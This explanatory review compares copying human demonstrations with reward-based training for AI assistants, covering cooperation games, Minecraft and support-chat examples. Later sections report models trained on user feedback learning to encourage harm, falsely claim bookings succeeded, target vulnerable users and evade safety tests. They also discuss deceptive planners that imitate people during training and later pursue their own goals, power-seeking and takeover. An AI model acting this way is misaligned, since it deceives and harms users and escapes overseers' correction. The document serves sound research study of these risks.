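Better copying methods have since raised the scores. In *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026) used a vision-language model to describe what was distinctive about each recorded game. They then trained a copy to generate a representation of such a description as it played, and to choose its actions accordingly. With a simulated human, this copy averaged 151.8 in Cramped Room and 227.6 in Asymmetric Advantages, compared with 115.8 and 215.8 for a copy that used the same type of network without descriptions. A copy's poor score can therefore reflect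 the copying method. Their Overcooked tests didn't include real people.

Other researchers have made agents trained by self-play much better at working with people. Carroll and colleagues had trained a separate agent for each kitchen, and suggested that training one agent on many kitchens might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, did this with computer-generated kitchens. Without using human demonstrations, they trained a varied set of partners by self-play, then trained a new agent to cooperate with all of them. When 73 people played with it in two kitchens it had never seen, the new agent scored higher than five other agents, and people rated it the most adaptable. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also reports good results with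 40 people for agents trained with varied, imperfect artificial partners, although the agents generally scored lower with people than with other AI agents.

Zhang and colleagues report that more than 700 papers have used Overcooked to study cooperation with new partners. In both their study and Carroll and colleagues' original one, a copy stood in for the human partner in simulation, but real people never played with a copy. These two studies therefore provide little direct evidence about how well a copied assistant works with a person.

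An agent can also score well without being good at helping. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), which describes software for such experiments, reports that a strong agent can do most of the cooking alone. Pairs of people improved as they worked out a shared strategy, but the scores of people playing with the agent stayed about the same, even as the share of dishes each delivered changed. To measure complementarity, researchers would also need to know what the agent scores when its partner does nothing. In Forced Coordination that score is zero, so any points there come from working together.

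### DeepMind's playhouse

DeepMind did test a copied assistant with people, and it used far more data. It built a simulated playhouse with several rooms full of toys and household objects. One person, the setter, gave instructions or asked questions, and another, the solver, carried them out or answered. A setter might ask for a row of yellow fruit, or whether there was a blue duck in a room without furniture. The solver had to work out what the setter wanted, so a model trained to copy the solver learned the assistant's role.

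*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), an earlier and simpler version of this work, found that interactive training and additional training objectives improved on copying actions alone. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes a larger attempt. The team recorded about 310,000 five-minute sessions, or 2.94 years of play, and used 275,676 of them for training. The agent, MIA, learned to predict the solver's movements and words. It also learned to judge whether an image and an instruction came from the same session, which improved its performance. MIA was therefore not trained by behaviour cloning alone, but its training used no reward.

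When people acted as setters and judged the results, MIA succeeded more than 70% of the time. The 75% in the abstract is MIA's success rate as a share of the rate for human solvers (DeepMind, 2021), which puts the human rate at around 95%. The setters behaved as they had with human solvers and didn't try to make the agent fail.

Log loss didn't reliably predict these results, and some changes to the network improved it but made the agent worse. Agents always did worse with people when their training stopped at the lowest loss on held-out data. InstructGPT also benefited from training beyond that point. More data also raised success rates. MIA couldn't follow an instruction to clear a table or shelf because the recordings contained no such instructions, but about an hour of new demonstrations brought it close to the best possible performance on that task.

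*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the team then used human feedback to improve the copy. People watched recorded sessions and marked the moments when the solver made progress or a mistake, making about 5.1 million marks in 365,000 sessions. A reward model learned from the marks to estimate how well a session was going at any moment, and the agent earned a reward whenever that estimate rose. The agent continued to train on the original demonstrations at the same time.

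The improved agent succeeded in 89% of live sessions, or 92% to 93% of the human rate, and did significantly better than the agent trained only by copying. In tests on difficult recorded scenarios, it also beat a copying-only agent with more than twice as many parameters. On a test of placing one object next to another, further copying no longer helped, but reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. After two rounds of feedback on building towers, the agent outscored human solvers at that task.

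During this training the setter was a recording, so it couldn't respond to the agent. If the agent asked whether the setter meant the white ball or the red one, it got no answer. The people marking sessions could reward a relevant question, but the agent couldn't practise using the reply. This may be one reason feedback improved movement more than conversation. The team also trained an agent with a model that imitated human setters and could respond. That agent did as well in live sessions as the one trained with recordings, but worse on the difficult scenarios.

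### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) more directly compares a copied assistant with one trained in an assistance game. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than 10^400 possible plans. Each correct change to a block earns one point and each wrong change loses one. Digging out a foundation after the person has marked its edges requires little knowledge of the plan, while adding the final decorations requires much more.

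To train an assistant by practice, the researchers needed a simulated builder. They recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses, nine with the person working alone and nine with help from an experienced player. They then compared several models of the builder. In the table below, the log loss is for people building alone, and the last two columns show how much of the house each builder had completed.

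| Builder | Log loss on people's actions | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by reinforcement learning (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Copy of people | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Copy combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | not applicable | 80% | 95% |

The copy predicted people's actions best but built much more slowly than they did, probably because its errors accumulated. Adding a search for actions that advance the plan slightly worsened its log loss but made its pace much more realistic. The researchers chose this combination as their simulated builder.

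A standard reinforcement learning method had failed in earlier tests with a purely copied builder. Most early guesses about the plan were wrong and lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Even the best version contributed only about 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself and searching ahead through possible moves. Searching ahead requires knowing the reward for each move and what the other player will do. Here, both depend on the hidden plan, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict the finished house, the builder's next action, the best action for the assistant and the expected reward. The search then relies on these predictions.

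The researchers trained the copied assistant in two stages, much as language models are trained. First, they had the copied builder construct houses in 10,000 simulated sessions, removed the plans from the records, and trained a network to predict the builder's actions. Second, they fine-tuned this network on the experienced player's actions in the nine sessions with an assistant. They tried 540 combinations of training settings and kept the one whose assistant built the most.

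They tested the assistants on new houses with the simulated builder, and then with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times. After a practice build, they built it alone, with the copy, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant, in random order. The researchers didn't tell participants anything about the assistant they were working with. Participants rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

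| Assistant | Share of the house it built in simulation | Simulated builder's actions | Average rating from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 245 | not applicable |
| First stage of copying only | 2.3% | 240 | not tested |
| Copy of the human assistant | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Expert human | not tested | not tested | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone. They liked that it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the participant removed one or two blocks, it removed the other extra blocks. They described the copied assistant as no help at all.

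### Why the copied assistant failed

Despite these ratings, copying may still be able to produce a good assistant. The copy learned from a human assistant, and participants rated the human assistant in the study highest. If the player in the recordings was about as good as the one in the study, a faithful copy should have earned close to 4.0. This copy earned 1.7, so it was far from faithful.

Hidden knowledge explained why the copy in the "please cancel it" example never asked, but it can't explain this failure. The human assistant in Minecraft couldn't see the plan or talk to the builder, so he had to infer the plan from the builder's actions, as the copy did. Participants are also unlikely to have treated the copy differently because they thought it was a machine, since nobody told them which assistant they had.

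The shortage of data is a much better explanation. Only nine of the 18 sessions included an assistant. If each lasted about 20 minutes, the copy had three hours of help to learn from, compared with almost three years of play in DeepMind's playhouse. The 10,000 simulated sessions couldn't make up for this, because they contained no examples of helping a builder. The network learned from them what houses look like and what a builder tends to do next, but a good assistant often needs to do something else, such as work on the foundation while the builder starts on a wall.

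AssistanceZero started from the same 18 recordings but then trained for about 8 million time steps with a simulated builder, according to the settings that Laidlaw and colleagues report. Its training also used the true plan of every house. The assistants being compared therefore differ in experience and training information as well as in objective. In a separate test, AssistanceZero did just as well without searching ahead, so extra computation during play doesn't explain the gap.

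The experiment supports the conclusion that when recordings of good assistants are scarce, and a developer can simulate the user and score the result, practice can get much more out of the same recordings than copying can. To find out whether copying stops improving as data is added, researchers would need to repeat the comparison with perhaps 90 and then 900 recorded sessions of help. More demonstrations made a large difference to the hardest cases in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping task. If the copied Minecraft assistant stopped improving well below the human assistant's level, that would be evidence of a problem that more data can't fix, such as a network that can't represent what the human does.

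AssistanceZero also depended on copying for its simulated builder. The researchers trained assistants with eight different models of the builder and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with builders that had learned purely by reinforcement learning did worst, and those trained with a model that combined copied human behaviour with planning did best. Carroll and colleagues also got their best results with people from an agent trained with a model that copied human behaviour. In both experiments, copying was more useful for predicting what the human partner would do than for creating the assistant itself.

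## Copying people compared with rewarding outcomes

AssistanceZero learned to help through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own actions. *GFT* (2026) makes this method easy to compare with copying, because it rewrites supervised fine-tuning as a reinforcement learning problem with an unusual reward:

r(h, a) = 1 if a is exactly the reply the demonstrator gave, and 0 otherwise.

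The reward weights each match with the demonstrator's reply by 1/π(a | h), to correct for sampling replies from the model instead of the demonstrator. A reply that gets the customer back into his account but words the instructions slightly differently from the demonstrator earns 0, the same as one that tells him to delete the account. A reward for outcomes would score the first reply higher. It could also favour a reply that no demonstrator ever gave, as long as the model sometimes tries it.

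### Scoring a reply by the conversation it leads to

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, train language models with a reward that takes account of later turns. The score for a reply a is its action value,

average of R(h, a, f; g) over possible continuations f,

where h is the history, g is the user's goal and R is a score for the whole conversation. They estimate this average by simulation:

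1. The model writes a candidate reply.
2. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has the goal in its instructions and copies the style of the user's earlier messages.
3. The two continue the conversation for a limited number of turns.
4. A formula scores the result. It adds a measure of task success to a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, then subtracts a penalty for length.

The tasks were editing documents, writing code and solving mathematics problems. Wu and colleagues trained some versions of Llama 3.1 8B by supervised fine-tuning on simulated conversations built from the highest-scoring replies, which is behaviour cloning on demonstrations selected by outcome. They trained others to optimise the score more directly, using DPO or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The baselines were the original Llama model with and without a prompt encouraging it to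 ask questions.

| Model | Similarity to target document | Code that passed its tests | Correct maths answers | Engagement when editing documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| Llama with prompt | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
| Fine-tuned on selected conversations | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% | 68 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% | 78 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

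Copying the selected conversations helped a little, and optimising the score further usually helped more. Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% in task performance relative to the baseline. In absolute terms, the online DPO model gained 2 percentage points in coding and 4 in mathematics over the prompted model. The largest gain was in engagement, which the training rewarded directly.

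Part of the improvement came from looking ahead. In the document task, models did worse when the same kind of score covered only the immediate reply. One coding example shows why. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words, without giving details. One reply guesses and adds steps nobody asked for, while another asks which options the user wants. A judge that rated immediate helpfulness preferred the guess. The question got a much higher look-ahead score, because the user's answer led to correct code.

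The trained model was less good at judging when a question was necessary. Wu and colleagues took a version trained only on the coding task and tested it on questions about a text, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16% before training, but also in 28% of the unambiguous cases, up from 10%.

Wu and colleagues then asked 201 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants, and to rate the assistant. Participants weren't told which one they had, and each exchanged at least eight turns with it. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM. People using it also finished 10.4% faster than those using plain Llama and 15.6% faster than those using the prompted version, which often asked unnecessary questions. Ratings of plain Llama fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of the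 other two rose.

This is good evidence that rewarding an assistant for later effects can improve it for real people, although the participants rated the quality of their own documents. It doesn't settle whether the reward beats copying, because none of the three assistants had learned from recordings of skilled human editors helping writers, which would be the strongest version of behaviour cloning.

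### How far to trust a simulated user

The human study matters because the other results come from simulated users like the one in training, and a model can learn habits that work only on the simulator, GPT-4o-mini. When the customer writes "please cancel it", an assistant that asks what he means earns 0.90 if he always answers, and one that assumes the likelier meaning earns 0.70. If a quarter of real customers leave when the assistant asks, and an abandoned chat earns nothing, asking earns 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675, slightly less than guessing. An assistant trained with a simulated customer who always answers would still ask every time.

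Several papers from 2026 try to improve the simulated user. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) calibrates it by supervised fine-tuning before the assistant practises with it, so the model of the person again comes from copying. To measure what calibration adds, the experiments include a version that uses an ordinary language model instructed to act as a user. Another version trains the assistant on fixed conversation logs, where the histories don't reflect its own earlier replies, so distribution shift also occurs in reward training.

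In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated user assesses every reply in the first person, and the assistant learns to maximise the average rating. The final test uses 1,024 tasks, each with a checklist of 10 to 12 objective requirements. The checklists are a sensible precaution because an assistant could raise the simulated user's ratings without doing the task any better.

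*CollabBench* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V3.1 to play teammates with different personalities in cooperative games, and trains a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning alone, without demonstrations. It also tests the trained agent with real people. It keeps 10 household-game scenarios for testing but trains on all five cooking-game scenarios, so a higher cooking score may partly reflect familiarity with those kitchens.

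Variety among simulated users helps only if it includes the ways real users differ. In the AssistanceZero experiments, the assistants trained with the least human-like simulated builders did worst, and a company that simulates its customers should expect a similar result.

### Inferring a reward and then optimising it

A company that has recordings but no measure of outcomes can try to infer the reward from the recordings. In the version of inverse reinforcement learning that Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, apply to language models, any candidate reward r defines a policy

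π(a | h) proportional to π₀(a | h) × exp(r(h, a)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets how closely the new policy stays to it. The method looks for the reward whose policy makes the demonstrations most probable. Training alternates between three steps:

1. The model writes its own replies to the recorded prompts.
2. The reward model changes so that it scores the demonstrations higher and the model's replies lower.
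3. Reinforcement learning moves the model towards replies that the reward model now scores higher.

Once the reward model can no longer tell the two kinds of reply apart, it has no reason to change further.

If the reward model could give every reply its own score without limit, this method would have the same solution as behaviour cloning, because every policy would fit some reward. The methods differ because the reward is limited and because of how the training works in practice. Li and colleagues give an example with three equally probable replies, of which only the third appears in the data. Behaviour cloning gives the third reply a probability of 100%. If the reward has to lie between 0 and R, and R/β is 2, this method gives it at most 79% and leaves about 11% for each of the others. Li and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since a pretrained model has already learned many useful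 things that the demonstrations don't show. But in the support chat, it could also leave some probability that the model tells customers to delete their accounts.

The more important attraction of inferring a reward is generalisation. Zeng and colleagues explain in their 2026 overview that a model optimising an inferred reward can act differently from the demonstrations in ways that still fit what the demonstrator seems to want.

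The gains over fine-tuning have been mostly modest. Li and colleagues report that a model's average score on a set of standard tests rose from 59.5% to 61.0%. In their 2025 paper on learning rewards from demonstrations, Zeng and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on a similar set from 60.0% to 62.8%, and its score in a test of two-turn conversations from 5.4 to 6.6 out of 10. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write summaries like those of a much larger model. GPT-4 chose the small model's summary over the larger model's 24% of the time after fine-tuning and 33% after reward learning. The larger model had already been trained on human preferences, so its demonstrations contained some information about those preferences.

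*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs less computation and can learn from the recorded demonstrations alone. It adds a penalty to the log loss that ties the probability of each token to the estimated value of what follows it. With the penalty set to zero, the method is ordinary behaviour cloning. Adding the penalty gave small improvements in summarising, mathematics and translation, and larger ones in the variety of the model's answers.

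*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that fine-tuning already contains an implicit reward for each token. Recovering this reward and optimising it with reinforcement learning made the model better at following instructions. The method in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a judge alongside the model, and the only reward is the judge's probability that an answer is a reference answer. The demonstrations need to contain only answers, so the model can develop its own reasoning.

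### Why the inferred reward is ambiguous

*Learning from Failures* (2025) points out that the language-model methods still have the old problem that many rewards fit the same behaviour. In the support logs, a reward for solving problems and a reward for sounding like an experienced agent might both score the agent's replies above a novice model's. But an assistant optimised for the second reward could become more polished without solving anything.

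Sun and van der Schaar describe a practical form of this. They trained small models on demonstrations from GPT-4, a much larger model. A reward model that compares GPT-4's answers with a small model's can succeed by recognising GPT-4's verbs and formatting, without learning what makes an answer good. They therefore compared the small model's answers before and after fine-tuning, so that both sets came from nearly the same model. The fine-tuned model then wrote several answers, and they used the reward model to choose one. A GPT-4 judge preferred the chosen answer to ordinary fine-tuned output in 68% of comparisons on harmlessness and 93% on helpfulness. These differences are large, but choosing among several answers takes more computation, and GPT-4 may have favoured answers that resembled its own.

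An inferred reward also tracks quality better on some tasks than on others. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that it had a correlation of 0.64 with a standard quality measure for summaries, but only 0.17 with whether a mathematics answer was correct. Most of a worked solution can look right even when the final number is wrong.

Zeng and colleagues inferred a reward from ordinary chats. Its average accuracy at choosing the better of two replies on a public test rose from 56% to 70%, but its accuracy on safety questions fell from 62% to 49%, about what guessing would achieve. The chats probably contained too few dangerous requests to show how a good assistant handles them. A developer who optimised that reward strongly would have little reason to expect safe behaviour.

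### When influencing the user pays

Even a reward that measures exactly what the developer intended can cause trouble if it depends on what a person does next. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this by training Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of the starting situations, of which there were about 128,000 across four settings. In each round, the researchers had the model hold new conversations, then trained it on those that users had rated especially high or low.

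| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to do something harmful and likes encouragement | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure about trying something harmful | To leave out the bad consequences |
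| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and it also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The booking result is especially relevant to the support company, because customers often can't see whether a refund has gone through. An honest human agent would tell them when a refund failed, and so would a model that copied the agent faithfully. Training a model to maximise customers' immediate satisfaction could instead reward it for falsely saying that the refund had gone through.

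In another experiment, only 2% of the therapy users responded well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while it treated everybody else properly. In a hypothetical case, if ordinary users liked honest replies 80% of the time and encouraging ones 20% of the time, while vulnerable users liked honest replies 30% of the time and encouraging ones 90% of the time, a model would get the most approval by encouraging only the vulnerable users.

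| Policy | Average share of positive ratings |
|---|---|
| Honest with everybody | 79.0% |
| Encourages everybody | 21.4% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable 2% | 80.2% |

The targeted policy does better, but a developer watching the average would see only a slight improvement. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity didn't reveal the problem in the 2% experiment either, because the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's.

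Williams and colleagues found that adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it made the models look safer on the standard tests. They also found that using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

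These experiments used only simulated users, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. The conversations had only one or two assistant turns. In exploratory runs with up to ten turns, harmful behaviour didn't increase much, apparently because training was unstable. The experiments show that this kind of reward can teach manipulation quickly, but not how often it would with real customers.

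A company could avoid the lie about the refund by rewarding refunds that actually arrive. It would still have to decide what to do about customers who never ask for one. If the success rate counts only refunds that customers request, the assistant can improve it by discouraging difficult requests. Chen and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own proposal to reward the results of a collaboration. CollabLLM's reward combines task success with engagement and brevity, and none of these terms penalises manipulation.

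### The safety case for copying

Copying doesn't reward a model for influencing people. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a safety case for copying that addresses the most extreme risk, in which an advanced AI system takes control of humanity and causes or allows its extinction. They argue that no human has ever had such control and that very few would accept extinction if they did, so a system that took control and caused or allowed extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of a person. Training that makes a model harder to distinguish from people therefore pushes it away from such behaviour.

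The argument holds even if the copy is imperfect. Suppose that taking control would need 1,000 separate actions that no person would take, and that at each step the copy has a 1% chance of taking the necessary action. If its errors are independent, the chance that it completes the plan is 0.01^1000, which is effectively zero. The danger comes from errors with a common cause, such as a part of the model that pursues its own goal. Most of the objections Cohen and Hutter discuss are attempts to explain how a copy could come to contain such a part.

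David Krueger gives a simple version in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019):

1. People plan, so a flexible model that imitates their decisions will probably learn something like their planning process.
2. It probably won't learn exactly the right process.
3. The result could therefore be a planner with goals that people don't share, and such a planner is likely to seek power or resources as a means to those goals.

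For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, while the model learns to plan as she does but without that limit. Krueger is unsure how serious the problem is and notes that small mistakes in the learned process may be harmless.

Cohen and Hutter treat this mainly as a claim that optimal planning is simpler than human planning, so a model may learn the simpler one. They reply that a model capable of taking over the world should be able to learn that people don't plan that way. Even when people work very carefully, they do nothing like seizing control of the world to ensure success. Some recorded actions might be easy to predict by assuming optimal planning, but the model would have to predict the rest of the data too, and switching between human and optimal planning would make it more complicated. If a small change to the model would make it predict people better, training should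 make that change.

This reply is convincing where the recordings distinguish the two kinds of planner, but weaker for Krueger's own example. In support chats that all end within 20 turns, an agent who plans 20 turns ahead and one who plans without limit may write the same messages, in which case log loss can't distinguish them. Broader data would help, since people in general get tired, give up and settle for good enough. The disagreement depends on how much of human behaviour the training data cover, and on what the model does in situations they don't cover.

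A second objection, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is that a planner inside the model might imitate people during training to avoid being changed, then pursue its own goal once the model is in use. Cohen and Hutter give two replies. First, such a planner would need to believe that it is part of a computer program and that its choices will later affect the outside world. Predicting people well doesn't require these beliefs. Second, the model must also contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the planner's only useful contribution is to accept that part's answer every time. A constant "yes" would have the same effect, so training should gradually put the planner's parameters to better use. Cohen and Hutter say the second reply isn't conclusive, because it depends on the design of the network.

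They also discuss Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that a model able to simulate human planning must be able to plan. They agree that such a model can work out plans but deny that it will therefore carry them out. The model plans in order to predict the person's next action, and it outputs that prediction.

The safety case for copying people is fairly strong under its assumptions, but few current assistants meet them. It assumes that the demonstrators are human, while some developers now train assistants to copy other language models, which may themselves have learned from rewards. Most assistants also go through reward training after the copying stage. The case concerns only extinction, so it doesn't cover the ordinary harm people do.

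### Optimising reward while staying close to a copy

Developers commonly combine the methods. They train a copy π₀ and then look for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The second term contains the same KL divergence that on-policy distillation minimises, with the copy in place of the teacher. A larger β penalises departures from the copy more heavily. The best policy is π₀(a | h) × exp(r(h, a)/β), rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1, which is the form used above for inferred rewards. DPO, which Wu and colleagues used for CollabLLM, comes from the same formula.

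In the earlier example, a customer writes "please cancel it". Cancelling the order earns an average reward of 0.70, cancelling the subscription earns 0.30, and asking which one the customer means earns 0.90. Suppose the copy asks 1% of the time and otherwise cancels the order or the subscription in a ratio of 7 to 3.

| β | Chance of asking | Chance of cancelling the order | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
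| The copy itself | 1% | 69% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1.4% | 77% | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 9.6% | 90% | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 44% | 56% | 0.79 |
| 0.02 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.90 |

When the penalty for moving away from the copy is high, the model barely changes. At 0.1, it mostly drops the worst reply, and it learns to ask only when the penalty is lower. If the copy never asked, the chance of asking would stay at zero in every row, because zero times any number is zero. A company whose annotators never ask questions should therefore add some demonstrations of asking before optimising the reward.

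The penalty also preserves whatever the reward doesn't measure. Two replies with equal reward keep the same relative probabilities as in the copy, so the assistant keeps the human agent's tone, and her bad habits, if the reward doesn't depend on them.

The protection against harmful replies is limited. If rewards lie between 0 and R, training can make a reply at most exp(R/β) times as probable as it was in the copy. With R/β = 10, that factor is about 22,000, so a reply that the copy gives in one chat in a million could appear in about 2% of chats if the reward wrongly favours it.

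Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this kind of penalty isn't reliable when the copy is only a predictor of the trusted person. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor is uncertain about what she would do, so it assigns some probability to actions she would never take. Suppose it gives one such action a probability of 1 in 1,000. A model that always takes that action receives a penalty of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, at that turn. With β = 0.05, this subtracts about 0.35 from the reward, and the model will still take the action if it earns enough more reward than the alternatives. If the penalty compared the model with the real person, it would be infinite, because she would never take that action.

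In a long interaction, the model may need to do this only once, and its average divergence per turn would still be small. More capable models could also be better at finding such openings. As an alternative, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain what the person would do. The support company would then need an experienced agent available to answer while the assistant is working, so recordings alone would not be enough.
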